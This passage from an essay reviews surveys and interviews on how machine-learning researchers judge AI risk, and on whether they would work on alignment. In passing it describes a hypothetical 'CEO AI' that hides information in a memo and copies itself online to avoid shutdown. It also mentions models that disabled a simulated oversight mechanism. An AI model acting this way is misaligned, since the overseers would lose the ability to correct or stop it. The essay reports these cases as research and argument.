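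The forecasts about timing are even less consistent. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could do every task, so it could presumably do every job, but respondents in 2024 put the automation of all jobs 56 years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing put that date 17 years away. Others were asked how likely HLMI was by fixed future years, and their answers implied 34 years.

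Surveys of other groups, with other definitions, have produced very different figures. Grace and colleagues list several:

- In 2019, 524 authors from the same two ML conferences gave a median of 2 percent to an extremely bad long-run outcome.
- In 2022, 36 percent of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
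- Also in 2022, AI experts in a forecasting study gave a median of 3 percent to human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events, gave 0.38 percent.

The last two figures cover only extinction before a fixed date, while the AI Impacts question also includes disempowerment and its main version has no time limit. These differences probably explain some of the gap.

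Looser definitions of catastrophe produce higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things carried on as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a severe cyberattack might cause losses that large without threatening humanity's survival.

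### Why few researchers name extinction as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that did not ask for probabilities. In the summer of 2024, the researchers invited 99,516 authors of AI-related papers on a preprint server, including scientists who only apply AI in other fields, and analysed 4,260 replies. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

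Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). About 126 people (3.4 percent) cited existential risk, fewer than complained about hype.

The 3 percent figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control was a separate category with 4.0 percent, and its sample answer was about giving AI high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with human interests. Other categories covered advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). Together with the 3 percent category, these come to at most 12 percent, and probably less, because one answer could count under several headings. That is about the size of the largest single category, but a fair comparison would also merge malicious use with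 misuse, which gives up to 20.5 percent. However the answers are grouped, these researchers worried more about how people will use AI than about AI acting by itself.

This is compatible with the AI Impacts results because the two surveys asked different questions. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI eventually ends in catastrophe and a 95 percent chance that criminals will use cloned voices to rob pensioners next year. If asked for a probability of extinction, she says 10 percent. If asked what worries her most, she may well say fraud, because it is nearly certain, imminent, and perhaps already happening to someone she knows. She could also think that 10 percent is shockingly high but not have it on her mind when she answers the survey.

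The categories overlap as well. A terrorist group's use of AI to design a virus would count as malicious use in the London survey. In the AI Impacts survey, the same event could be part of a respondent's 10 percent estimate, since the main version of the question doesn't specify who or what causes the disaster. Grace has said it isn't entirely clear which bad outcomes her respondents have in mind, and that some wrote in risks other than extinction.

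The AI Impacts survey shows the same order of worries. It listed scenarios for the next thirty years and asked respondents how much concern each deserved. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83 percent said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 percent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 46 percent for very powerful AI systems with the wrong goals and 43 percent for a catastrophe caused by a system whose goals people had set badly. Both of these figures are well above 3 percent because respondents could express concern about as many scenarios as they liked.

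A recent but weak poll found both attitudes in a single sample. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9 percent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, 28.2 percent named structural harms such as concentrated power, and fewer named alignment problems. Yet more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already exists, which the poll defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll is poor evidence of a trend, because with 103 respondents chance alone could move most of these figures by eight or ten points, and because it followed weeks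 of news about AI incidents and a much-publicised resignation at Anthropic.

Researchers' beliefs about AGI seem to affect what they worry about. In the London survey, which didn't define the term, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable. Among those who agreed, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1 percent of the others. The others were more likely to name hype (10 percent, compared with 2 percent). This is roughly what one would expect, since people who don't think AGI will be built have little reason to worry about its goals.

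Both surveys also found that researchers are mostly positive about AI. Only 9 percent of the London respondents thought the risks outweigh the benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group (40.9 percent) saw both high risks and high benefits. People in that group could truthfully express alarm in one survey and optimism in another.

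### The quarrel over method

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts question is a bad one because it assumes that people who build AI have privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that reducing each person's view to one number shows very little about how uncertain and varied those views are, and leaves no room for someone who would describe the danger in other terms. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey series focuses on existential risk. Some researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning specialist at Oregon State University, won't take part.

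Grace defended the series in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She concedes that AI researchers' forecasts are unreliable and often inconsistent, but she thinks they are useful for two reasons. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that none did, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are probably better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

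Her first reason is sound, and it doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate. The second is weaker, because someone can know how a neural network learns without knowing how governments will respond to one that misbehaves. The 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude after they saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that researchers would be so easily swayed, since those who have thought a lot about AI risk give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't. Even so, the 10 percent figure is better evidence of what researchers believe than of how large the risk is.

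The dispute is also about non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. Grace compares the 15 percent response to her 2023 round with 4 percent for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everybody who started the questionnaire, and the replies they analysed come to 4.3 percent of the invitations. The same calculation for the 2024 AI Impacts round gives 8 percent, because the organisers removed 472 of the 2,052 replies after finding that they had invited some people by mistake. AI Impacts still has the higher response rate, but by less than Grace's comparison suggests.

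AI Impacts also tried harder to get a balanced sample. It paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders, while the London team offered no payment. The AI Impacts invitation in 2023 described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The questions about extinction can't have driven many people away, since 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. About 15 percent of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

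Grace found some imbalance in who responded. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers overall, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so more responses from them would have raised the overall estimates. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to say why. Only 12 did, and two objected to the research itself, one because they opposed campaigns to slow AI down and the other because they thought long-term risks took attention away from systemic problems. Twelve answers from some 18,000 people who didn't respond are too few to show how common such objections are.

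The most useful check for bias is to look at respondents who had discussed superhuman machines a few times at most, since they are unlikely to have filled in the questionnaire to sound an alarm. In 2023 their median estimate of the risk was 5 percent, the same as in the whole sample. That makes it very unlikely that committed safety advocates produced the result. It also makes the result weaker as expert opinion, because many respondents were giving a first impression.

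Grace says it would take massive bias to produce her results. That depends on which result she means. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. With a 15 percent response rate, the median for everyone invited falls below 5 percent if the corresponding share among non-respondents was under about 49 percent:

0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 49 ≈ 50

A nine-point difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't is not very large. But for the true share to be only one in four, the share among non-respondents would have to be about 19 percent, a third of the share among respondents. That seems unlikely, since the invitation didn't mention risk. A modest difference between the two groups could therefore change the exact median, but not the finding that a large minority of researchers, and possibly most, take the danger seriously.

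The London survey is more vulnerable to this problem, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. But it is still the better guide to what researchers think of first, because respondents filled in a blank box without being prompted.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* investigates the reasons for these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses (about 10 percent). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table covers eight of the statements and gives the share of respondents who agreed with each, along with the average rating in each professional group.

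| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
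| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing ML methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If 77 percent think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent think those risks are overstated, at least 20 percent must think both. The two views are compatible, since someone might believe that newspapers exaggerate the danger and that engineers should still take precautions. But the overlap means the 77 percent includes quite a few people whom most safety advocates would call sceptics.

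Respondents who saw future AI as a tool without goals were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch a misbehaving system off. They also generally wanted AGI sooner. Those who expected AI to develop drives towards self-preservation were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned. Field describes these as two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. But he measured correlations between statements and didn't sort respondents into two camps, so many of them may hold some beliefs from each.

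The averages suggest that the disagreement is mostly about control. Safety researchers and academics differ little on whether advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation (3.71 against 3.35), but they differ much more on whether people could always turn a bad system off (1.29 against 2.93). An academic may accept that a system would try to stay on but expect it to fail. Explaining instrumental convergence again would do little to persuade that academic, who would want to know how a program on a server could stop an engineer from cutting the power. These comparisons are rough because the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, and many of them came from a fellowship in which Field himself took part.

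People often misquote one of Field's results, and his own abstract encourages the mistake by giving 21 percent as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Since some of that 63 percent had heard of it, the total share who had is more than 37 percent.

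Researchers can have an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most knew next to nothing about the term safety researchers use for this. Unfamiliar vocabulary is also common within ML. In the same survey, 43 percent knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, the standard name for fitting a model by making its average error on the training data as small as possible, though many of them must do this every week.

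Field found that people more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. He suggests that much of the scepticism may come from not knowing the literature, but the correlation is too weak to give that much support. Familiarity is associated with only about 5 percent of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). Some of that may come from the safety researchers, who know the term from their job and chose the job because they were already worried, so a fairer test would leave them out.

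Another of Field's comparisons shows a more dramatic difference but rests on few people. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight (using AI systems to check others), only 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only 23 percent of the sample, or about 25 people, were familiar with the idea, so the 15 percent who agreed were roughly four people. A comparison like this also can't show that reading changed anyone's mind. When Field gave his respondents a short passage to read, their views barely changed.

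### Approval of safety research

Researchers have become more favourable to safety research since 2016, but nearly all of the change came before 2023. The share who wanted society to give it more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022. Only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Since then the share has risen only to 70 and then 72 percent, changes too small to mean much, despite ChatGPT, the open letters of 2023 and the first summit on AI safety.

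AI Impacts defines safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than at improving what it can do. This definition covers many risks besides extinction. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI, but it made no difference to their answers, possibly because they were already thinking of safety in broad terms.

The surveys' questions about an argument by Stuart Russell bear more directly on what researchers should do themselves. Russell warned that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is one way of describing the alignment problem. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents in general didn't think it more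 valuable to work on today than other problems.

This result deserves more attention than it usually gets alongside the extinction estimates. Researchers who think a problem is important but no more valuable to work on now may believe it's too early, because the systems that would have the problem don't exist yet, or too hard, so effort spent on it would be wasted. Or they may expect ordinary progress to solve it. AI Impacts didn't ask researchers which of these reasons they had. The survey also predates the AI agents of the past two years, which have given researchers many more real systems to study, so someone who thought it was too early in 2023 might answer differently now.

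Researchers in the other surveys were similarly willing to accept responsibility in general terms. Two-thirds of those in the London survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Outright hostility to safety work seems to be rare. Very few of Field's respondents thought it was a waste of time, and those in industry were the least likely to think so.

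None of these surveys measures how willing researchers are to change their work. To measure that, a survey would have to include questions about what they would give up, such as whether a professor would give her next doctoral student a safety topic, or whether an engineer would take a safety job that paid a fifth less.

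## What interviews show about interest in safety work

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 ML researchers in February and March 2022, and 55 gave some kind of answer when asked whether they would work on alignment. Of those 55, three already did such work and 13 were potentially interested. Most of the others said no, including many who had agreed earlier in the interview that the alignment problem was dangerous.

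According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation didn't mention risk, as Gates (2022) explained in *Risks from Advanced AI June 2022*, a talk at Stanford, so people's views on it probably had little effect on whether they accepted. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent of the conference authors replied, and thought those who accepted were unusually friendly and had time to spare, and that some wanted the payment.

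They were also young, with a median age of about 30. Doctoral students made up 38 of the 97, and only three were full professors. A student has less to give up by changing subject than a professor with a laboratory, but may need a supervisor's permission.

### The "CEO AI"

Gates began with open questions about what excited and worried people in AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more. Most interviewees had not thought that far ahead. Gates then described the previous ten years of progress, up to the language model GPT-3, and asked whether AI would ever be able to replace all current human jobs, including those of a scientist or a chief executive. Gates loosely called this AGI. At some point, 73 people said it would happen. Of those, 32 percent expected it within 50 years and 40 percent in 50 to 200 years, and some gave more than one answer. Thirty people said at some point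 that it would never happen, though nine of them also gave a date.

Gates next introduced the alignment problem with a hypothetical company that tells a "CEO AI" to maximise profit, try not to exploit people, avoid running out of money and avoid side effects. Researchers don't know how to turn goals like these into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates asked what people thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will therefore "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

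Gates used the same CEO AI to explain instrumental convergence. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out some of the information, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Gates asked interviewees whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and whether that was dangerous.

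Gates also responded to interviewees' objections. When they said that engineers could physically stop the machine, Gates often replied that a system that reasons as well as a person might foresee this and copy itself onto the internet. The researchers' answers therefore reflect what they thought while talking to a well-prepared advocate, which may differ from what they would have written on a form. Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that supports ML researchers interested in safety, according to the staff profile *Vael Gates* from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, regardless of the quality of the arguments.

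### How many accepted the arguments

Of the researchers, 76 percent had heard of AI safety and 41 percent of AI alignment. Fifty-five people called the alignment argument valid at some point, and 40 never did. The counts for the instrumental argument were similar, at 55 and 36.

These counts use a generous rule, under which anyone who called an argument valid even once counts as accepting it. Of the 95 people who answered about the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid. If anyone who called it invalid even once were counted as rejecting it, at most 37 would have accepted it. Neither rule is obviously right for people thinking aloud about something that was new to many of them. One person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the coding, and Gates didn't check all of it. The exact numbers are therefore less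 reliable than the general finding that researchers were divided.

The question also combined two claims. Someone could agree that systems will not do exactly what their designers intended and still doubt that this is dangerous. Several of the common objections took this form. Some researchers said perfect alignment isn't necessary, and some said humans are badly aligned with one another too. Others expected developers to catch the problem in testing before release or to solve alignment in the normal course of their work.

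Objections to the instrumental argument were mostly about engineering. Researchers said that nobody would design a training goal that produced such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people called misuse a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were worse. Some researchers mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began partway through the interviews.

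Opinion differed by subfield. This table shows the share of people in each subfield who never called the argument valid. The subfields come from people's websites and Google Scholar profiles.

| Subfield | Never accepted the alignment argument | Never accepted the instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 56% | 44% |
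| Deep learning | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% |
| Robustness, fairness, interpretability and related work | 18% | 29% |

Reinforcement learning researchers found the alignment argument easy to accept, which makes sense because they often see agents collect a reward without doing what anyone wanted. But each subfield group had only 11 to 26 people, and the results changed with how people were grouped. When the analysis used people's own descriptions of their work instead, the share of deep learning researchers who never accepted the argument rose from 35 to 55 percent. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, a companion analysis of the interviews, Gates (2023) calls the subfield results chaotic and advises against trusting them.

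### Who would work on it

Gates worded the question about working on alignment in several ways, asking some people whether they had done or would do anything about the risks, and others what would motivate them to work on the subject. Some people misunderstood, including at least five who said they already did safety work but meant subjects such as privacy or robustness. The analysis counts their answers as a no, though Kohli might have counted them as a yes.

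Of the 55 people who answered, 13 (24 percent) were interested in safety work. The share among all 97 interviewees is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who thought AGI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. If everyone without a usable answer was uninterested, the share is 13 percent. The true share could be higher, because 18 of those without a usable answer had accepted the alignment argument, and some of them might well have been interested. Even 13 percent could be too high for ML researchers in general, since so few replied to the invitation.

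The published percentages are enough to work out how the answers divided.

| View of the alignment argument | Interested | Already working on it | No | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point | 9 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Never called it valid | 4 | 0 | 9 | 27 |
| Gave no view | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 3 | 35 | 46 |

Among people who gave a usable answer, 9 of the 37 who accepted the argument were interested in safety work (24 percent), compared with 4 of the 13 who never accepted it (31 percent). This is good evidence that accepting the argument isn't enough to make people interested, since two-thirds of those who accepted it and whom Gates asked said no. The comparison doesn't show that sceptics are just as willing to do the work, because Gates mostly asked the more receptive sceptics.

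Expecting AGI mattered more. All 13 interested people thought it would arrive eventually, and Gates found that people who expected it sooner were more interested. Of the 21 people who said only that AGI would never happen, five gave a usable answer about their interest, and none of those five was interested. The three people who already worked on alignment all expected AGI within 50 years, accepted both arguments and worked in universities.

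Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. In the Stanford talk, Gates added that some people thought the field hadn't yet settled on its questions. One person had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing, having met nobody else doing it.

The researchers who said no often felt that the problem wasn't theirs to solve. They had other priorities and interests, or their skills and jobs were in other areas. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems before they would consider working on it. Others said they wouldn't be a good fit because they weren't at the forefront of this kind of research. The case for moving also includes an argument about fit, but many of these researchers were judging their fit for a field they had only just heard described.

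Gates suspects that people understood the question too narrowly, as whether they were free to take on a project that related to their current research and fit their own idea of alignment, which some took to mean ethics. Gates concluded that advocates should offer researchers specific technical problems close to what they already do, instead of general philosophical ideas. This advice is based on what interested people said they needed, and Gates did not test whether a list of such problems would have changed what anyone worked on.

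Having a specific problem to work on may not be enough either. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), in which some passages are cut or summarised, is one of two transcripts that Gates published under the researchers' own names with their permission. Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, was far more sympathetic than most of the group and estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on safety research. He had little to show for it because he kept abandoning papers halfway. He would identify a problem, demonstrate it in a toy setting, and then find the result too obvious to publish. One idea was that a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour shouldn't conclude that a driver who crashes wanted to crash. He said that nearly every time he gave up, someone else wrote the same paper and it proved valuable.

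Duvenaud described his main research area as "a really fun niche" where he could make progress without a huge engineering team. His fear that the safety field would grow too fast gave him a reason not to recruit his colleagues. He thought fields do their best work before they gain enough prestige to attract people who mainly want status. He believed his own subject, statistics, had stagnated for 50 years and couldn't get rid of the people who cared about the wrong questions. If he is right, a larger field could be worse at choosing what to study, which would offset some of the benefit of adding a researcher.

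### Five months later

Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers at the end of July 2022, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to take new action in their work. The email was mainly meant to get agreement to release the transcripts, so Gates did not send it to the other 11 researchers, who had already agreed. If the interview had no such effects on the 15 who weren't contacted or didn't reply, the figures would be 43 and 12 percent of all 97.

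That is a lot for a conversation of under an hour, but both questions were vague. A "lasting effect" could mean that someone became more worried, or that they heard the case for worry and now found it weak. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report an effect (45 percent, compared with about 60 percent of everyone else). People may also have been polite to an interviewer they liked, and nobody checked what the 12 did. Some of those who answered no to the question about action mentioned projects or decisions, which suggests that people thought only substantial actions counted.

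None of the 12 people who acted had told Gates they were interested in working on alignment. Some had said no, and the rest had given no usable answer. Eleven of the 13 interested people answered the follow-up and none reported a new action, while 7 of the 28 who had said no did. With numbers this small, a gap like that would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. Still, the result makes stated interest look like a poor guide to what people do. Perhaps it is easy to express interest in a large, vague project and then do nothing, while someone who doesn't intend to change fields can still adjust a current project or mention the subject to a colleague.

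People who said at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind about something were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Gates found that neither a person's AGI forecast nor their view of the arguments reliably predicted an effect on their beliefs or work. Nearly all of the 12 who acted had never heard of AI alignment before, so the newness of the topic may have helped.

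In the companion analysis, people who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and to have more frequently cited papers. This is some evidence against the idea that only marginal researchers take the arguments seriously. But Gates examined many correlations without adjusting for the number, so some of them will have arisen by chance.

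Age made little difference in the interviews. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a forum post based on the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2022, found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. The larger sample is more reliable here, especially since Gates interviewed so few senior people.

### Researchers' doubts before and after 2022

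In the first round of its survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how far people's concerns about AI risk came from misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. It received 118 answers to the first part and 74 written explanations (Grace, 2017). Most respondents thought misunderstandings explained much of the concern, though Grace points out that they could still be concerned themselves.

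Grace read the three main groups of explanations as versions of one view. On this view, outsiders see a few impressive examples and assume AI can do much more, but those examples are a large part of what it can do. A system often fails on a slightly different version of its task, and people have to specify each problem very precisely. Nobody knows how to build a general system, and even building one that could live successfully as a rat would be wildly ambitious.

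She accepted that the researchers were probably right about the technology of the time, and concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. But she suspected that they had misread the disagreement. Many researchers see no point in worrying about something decades before it happens, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. Her question was also broad enough to cover both Stuart Russell's technical argument and newspaper stories about killer robots, so a respondent who wrote about misunderstandings may have been thinking only of the newspaper stories.

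In 2022, the most common reason people gave Gates for thinking AGI would never happen was still that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Objections about testing, oversight and the design of goals are less prominent in the 2016 answers. That may be because Gates presented people with two particular arguments, while AI Impacts gave them a blank text box, so the difference isn't good evidence that opinion had changed.

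The interviews took place about nine months before ChatGPT appeared. None of the dozen or so language-processing researchers gave a definite estimate of less than 50 years for AGI. After ChatGPT, which came from their own subfield, forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys moved sharply earlier. Since people who thought AGI was remote showed the least interest in alignment work, the same interviews today would probably find more interest. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a later set of interviews with safety specialists, many expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model like GPT-4, with additions that let it act on its own. The comparison is loose because these specialists already took the risk seriously, so their answers can't show how far ordinary ML researchers have moved.

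Some of the reasons researchers gave for turning down safety work have also become dated. In June 2022 Gates told the Stanford audience that current systems did not show instrumental incentives because they weren't good enough at reasoning. Researchers who asked for examples now have some to debate, including the models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after being told to reach a goal at all costs. But researchers who declined because their skills and jobs were in another subject would have much the same reason today.

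## Accounts by practitioners who hesitated, joined or left

Gates spoke to each researcher once and emailed most of them five months later, which is too little contact to show how doubts develop. People who write about their own doubts can cover years. Ada-Maaria, a Finnish data scientist who specialised in language processing, gives an unusually detailed account in her essay *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). She spent about four years around people who worried about AI, read what they recommended, took a course, and still couldn't say what she thought.

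### A data scientist who couldn't decide

Ada-Maaria had a master's degree in computer science and worked as an AI developer at a large consulting company. Her professors had taught her that the real dangers were biased data, surveillance, military use and lost jobs, and stories about AI taking over mostly amused her. In 2018, partly to keep seeing her friends, she started going to a university club for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A philosophy student there brought up AI risk, and she spent a lunch hour explaining to him how machine learning worked.

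In 2019 another philosophy student recommended that she read Christiano's papers and *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. She looked up Christiano and found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It seemed to her a list of ordinary good practices that companies would have to get right anyway, and Kohli was arguing something similar at the time. She soon gave up on the book. She told the club that she worried more about misuse, such as military drones, and nobody questioned this. She admits that she did nothing about misuse either.

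She then used what she calls "avoidance strategies". First she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Then, as she got more involved in the movement, she decided she wasn't talented enough for safety work. The career stories on 80,000 Hours featured exceptional people, and she took a passage in one podcast episode to mean that the work required a doctorate from a particular group at a top university. Another student took the same passage to mean that a motivated person didn't need a doctorate at all. A commenter on the essay who had studied psychology described months of the same avoidance, and thought that demanding requirements give everyone else permission not to care.

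She also tried the theory that "AI" meant two unrelated things. At work it meant statistical models that were useless without the right data, while in effective altruism it meant something limited only by computing power, to which her skills were irrelevant. She dropped the theory when an advertisement for a safety bootcamp sounded very much like her daily work. Finally, she told herself that other catastrophes were likelier, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. Then she noticed that she believed only in the catastrophes she knew nothing about, and wondered whether sceptical biologists were keeping quiet about the ones in their own field.

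By 2021 she was helping to run the Finnish effective altruism group. At least one person had started to take AI risk less seriously because she didn't seem to think it was important. She felt she ought to have a proper opinion, so she started reading.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously. She thought he explained well why the obvious safeguards would fail, but he also discussed giving an AI values modelled on those of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse, which made it hard for her to trust even the more sensible parts. She much preferred Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which discussed existing technology such as recommendation engines and used equations she recognised as real mathematics. Russell convinced her that people could study the subject meaningfully, though it still seemed very far from any method she knew.

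Her friends kept sending her links, which rarely settled anything, so she asked what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always found the subject important and had started reading for that reason. The same may be true of the better-read respondents in Field's survey. She also found three people who had worked in machine learning before they came to AI safety, and all of them named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. The sample is tiny, but the same book had pushed technically trained readers in opposite directions.

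Ada-Maaria was by then taking the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and noticed that she felt relieved after each meeting, as if the others had failed to find her out. She had been playing a version of herself who used the field's vocabulary, cited the right texts and spoke of safety as something "we" should work on. This let her join the conversations, but they couldn't change her mind because she never raised her real doubts. A facilitator of the course commented that they had deliberately encouraged a sceptical approach. Ada-Maaria replied that someone who doesn't know you can't tell performed scepticism from the real kind. Gates, who talked to strangers for less than an hour, would have had the same difficulty.

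She was afraid of both possible answers to whether AI safety was crucial. If it was, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI or worked with her was wrong. If it wasn't, a movement she admired for using reason and evidence had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question. They said yes, unless she began to work against AI safety. She concluded that the pressure to have a coherent opinion came mostly from herself.

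### Having no view and rejecting the argument

Ada-Maaria never rejected the case for worry. She thought the usual reasons for expecting alignment to be easy were bad, and was annoyed that her own university's online course gave one of them. She was more pessimistic than many safety researchers and couldn't see why they thought anyone could build a safe system.

She didn't know what the other side believed, so she couldn't tell whether she disagreed with it, whereas someone who rejects an argument can usually say which step is wrong. She wouldn't let herself care about the problem until she knew how important it was, so the practical result was the same as if she had rejected the argument. But a rebuttal wouldn't have helped her, because she had no definite objection to rebut.

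One commenter made more progress by asking her for three probabilities and giving his own. Neither of them defined AGI.

| | Ada-Maaria | Commenter |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 100 years | 1% | 50% |
| AGI leads to superintelligence | 99% | 70% |
| Superintelligence destroys humanity | 80% | 40% |
| All three (the product) | 0.8% | 14% |

Her second and third estimates are higher than his. If she had accepted his figure for AGI, her total would have been about 40 percent, nearly three times his. So they disagreed mainly about whether anyone would build AGI. Among the researchers Gates interviewed, beliefs about that question also mattered most to interest in safety work.

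Her doubt was mainly about data: she thought a system couldn't learn, for example, what a doctor's hands feel when they move a patient's joint, because nobody records it. The commenter replied that a generally intelligent system could collect the data itself, and she partly agreed. She disliked putting numbers on her beliefs and later wrote that her opinions kept changing, so the 1 percent may not have been a settled belief. She also thought AI systems without general intelligence could be dangerous.

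She wrote the essay several months before ChatGPT came out. A commenter on another forum post, *The AI people have been right a lot*, had a similar doubt and thought a forecast of AGI by 2047 was "ludicrously optimistic". After seeing later progress, the commenter now believes the safety community was right about how fast AI would improve, but treats its claims about risk as a separate matter. It would be harder for Ada-Maaria to separate the two, because if her other two estimates stayed the same, a higher chance of AGI would raise her estimate of catastrophe in proportion.

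Some people in the field treated her account as useful criticism. The designer of her course replied that the field had explained the problem badly, especially to ML practitioners, and that neither book was very persuasive. She had complained that the course described a trained model as "deceiving" its human evaluators when, in her view, the evaluators had been bad at labelling images. The designer changed the wording to say that the model had learned behaviour that misled the evaluators.

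Another commenter, who works on AGI safety, thought she should ideally work on something else and told her she didn't need to reach a conclusion. That was reasonable advice if fit matters as much as the usual case for safety work implies. Someone else disagreed, saying that if she kept going she would find either unstated assumptions in the field or real flaws in its argument.

### Other doubters in the same movement

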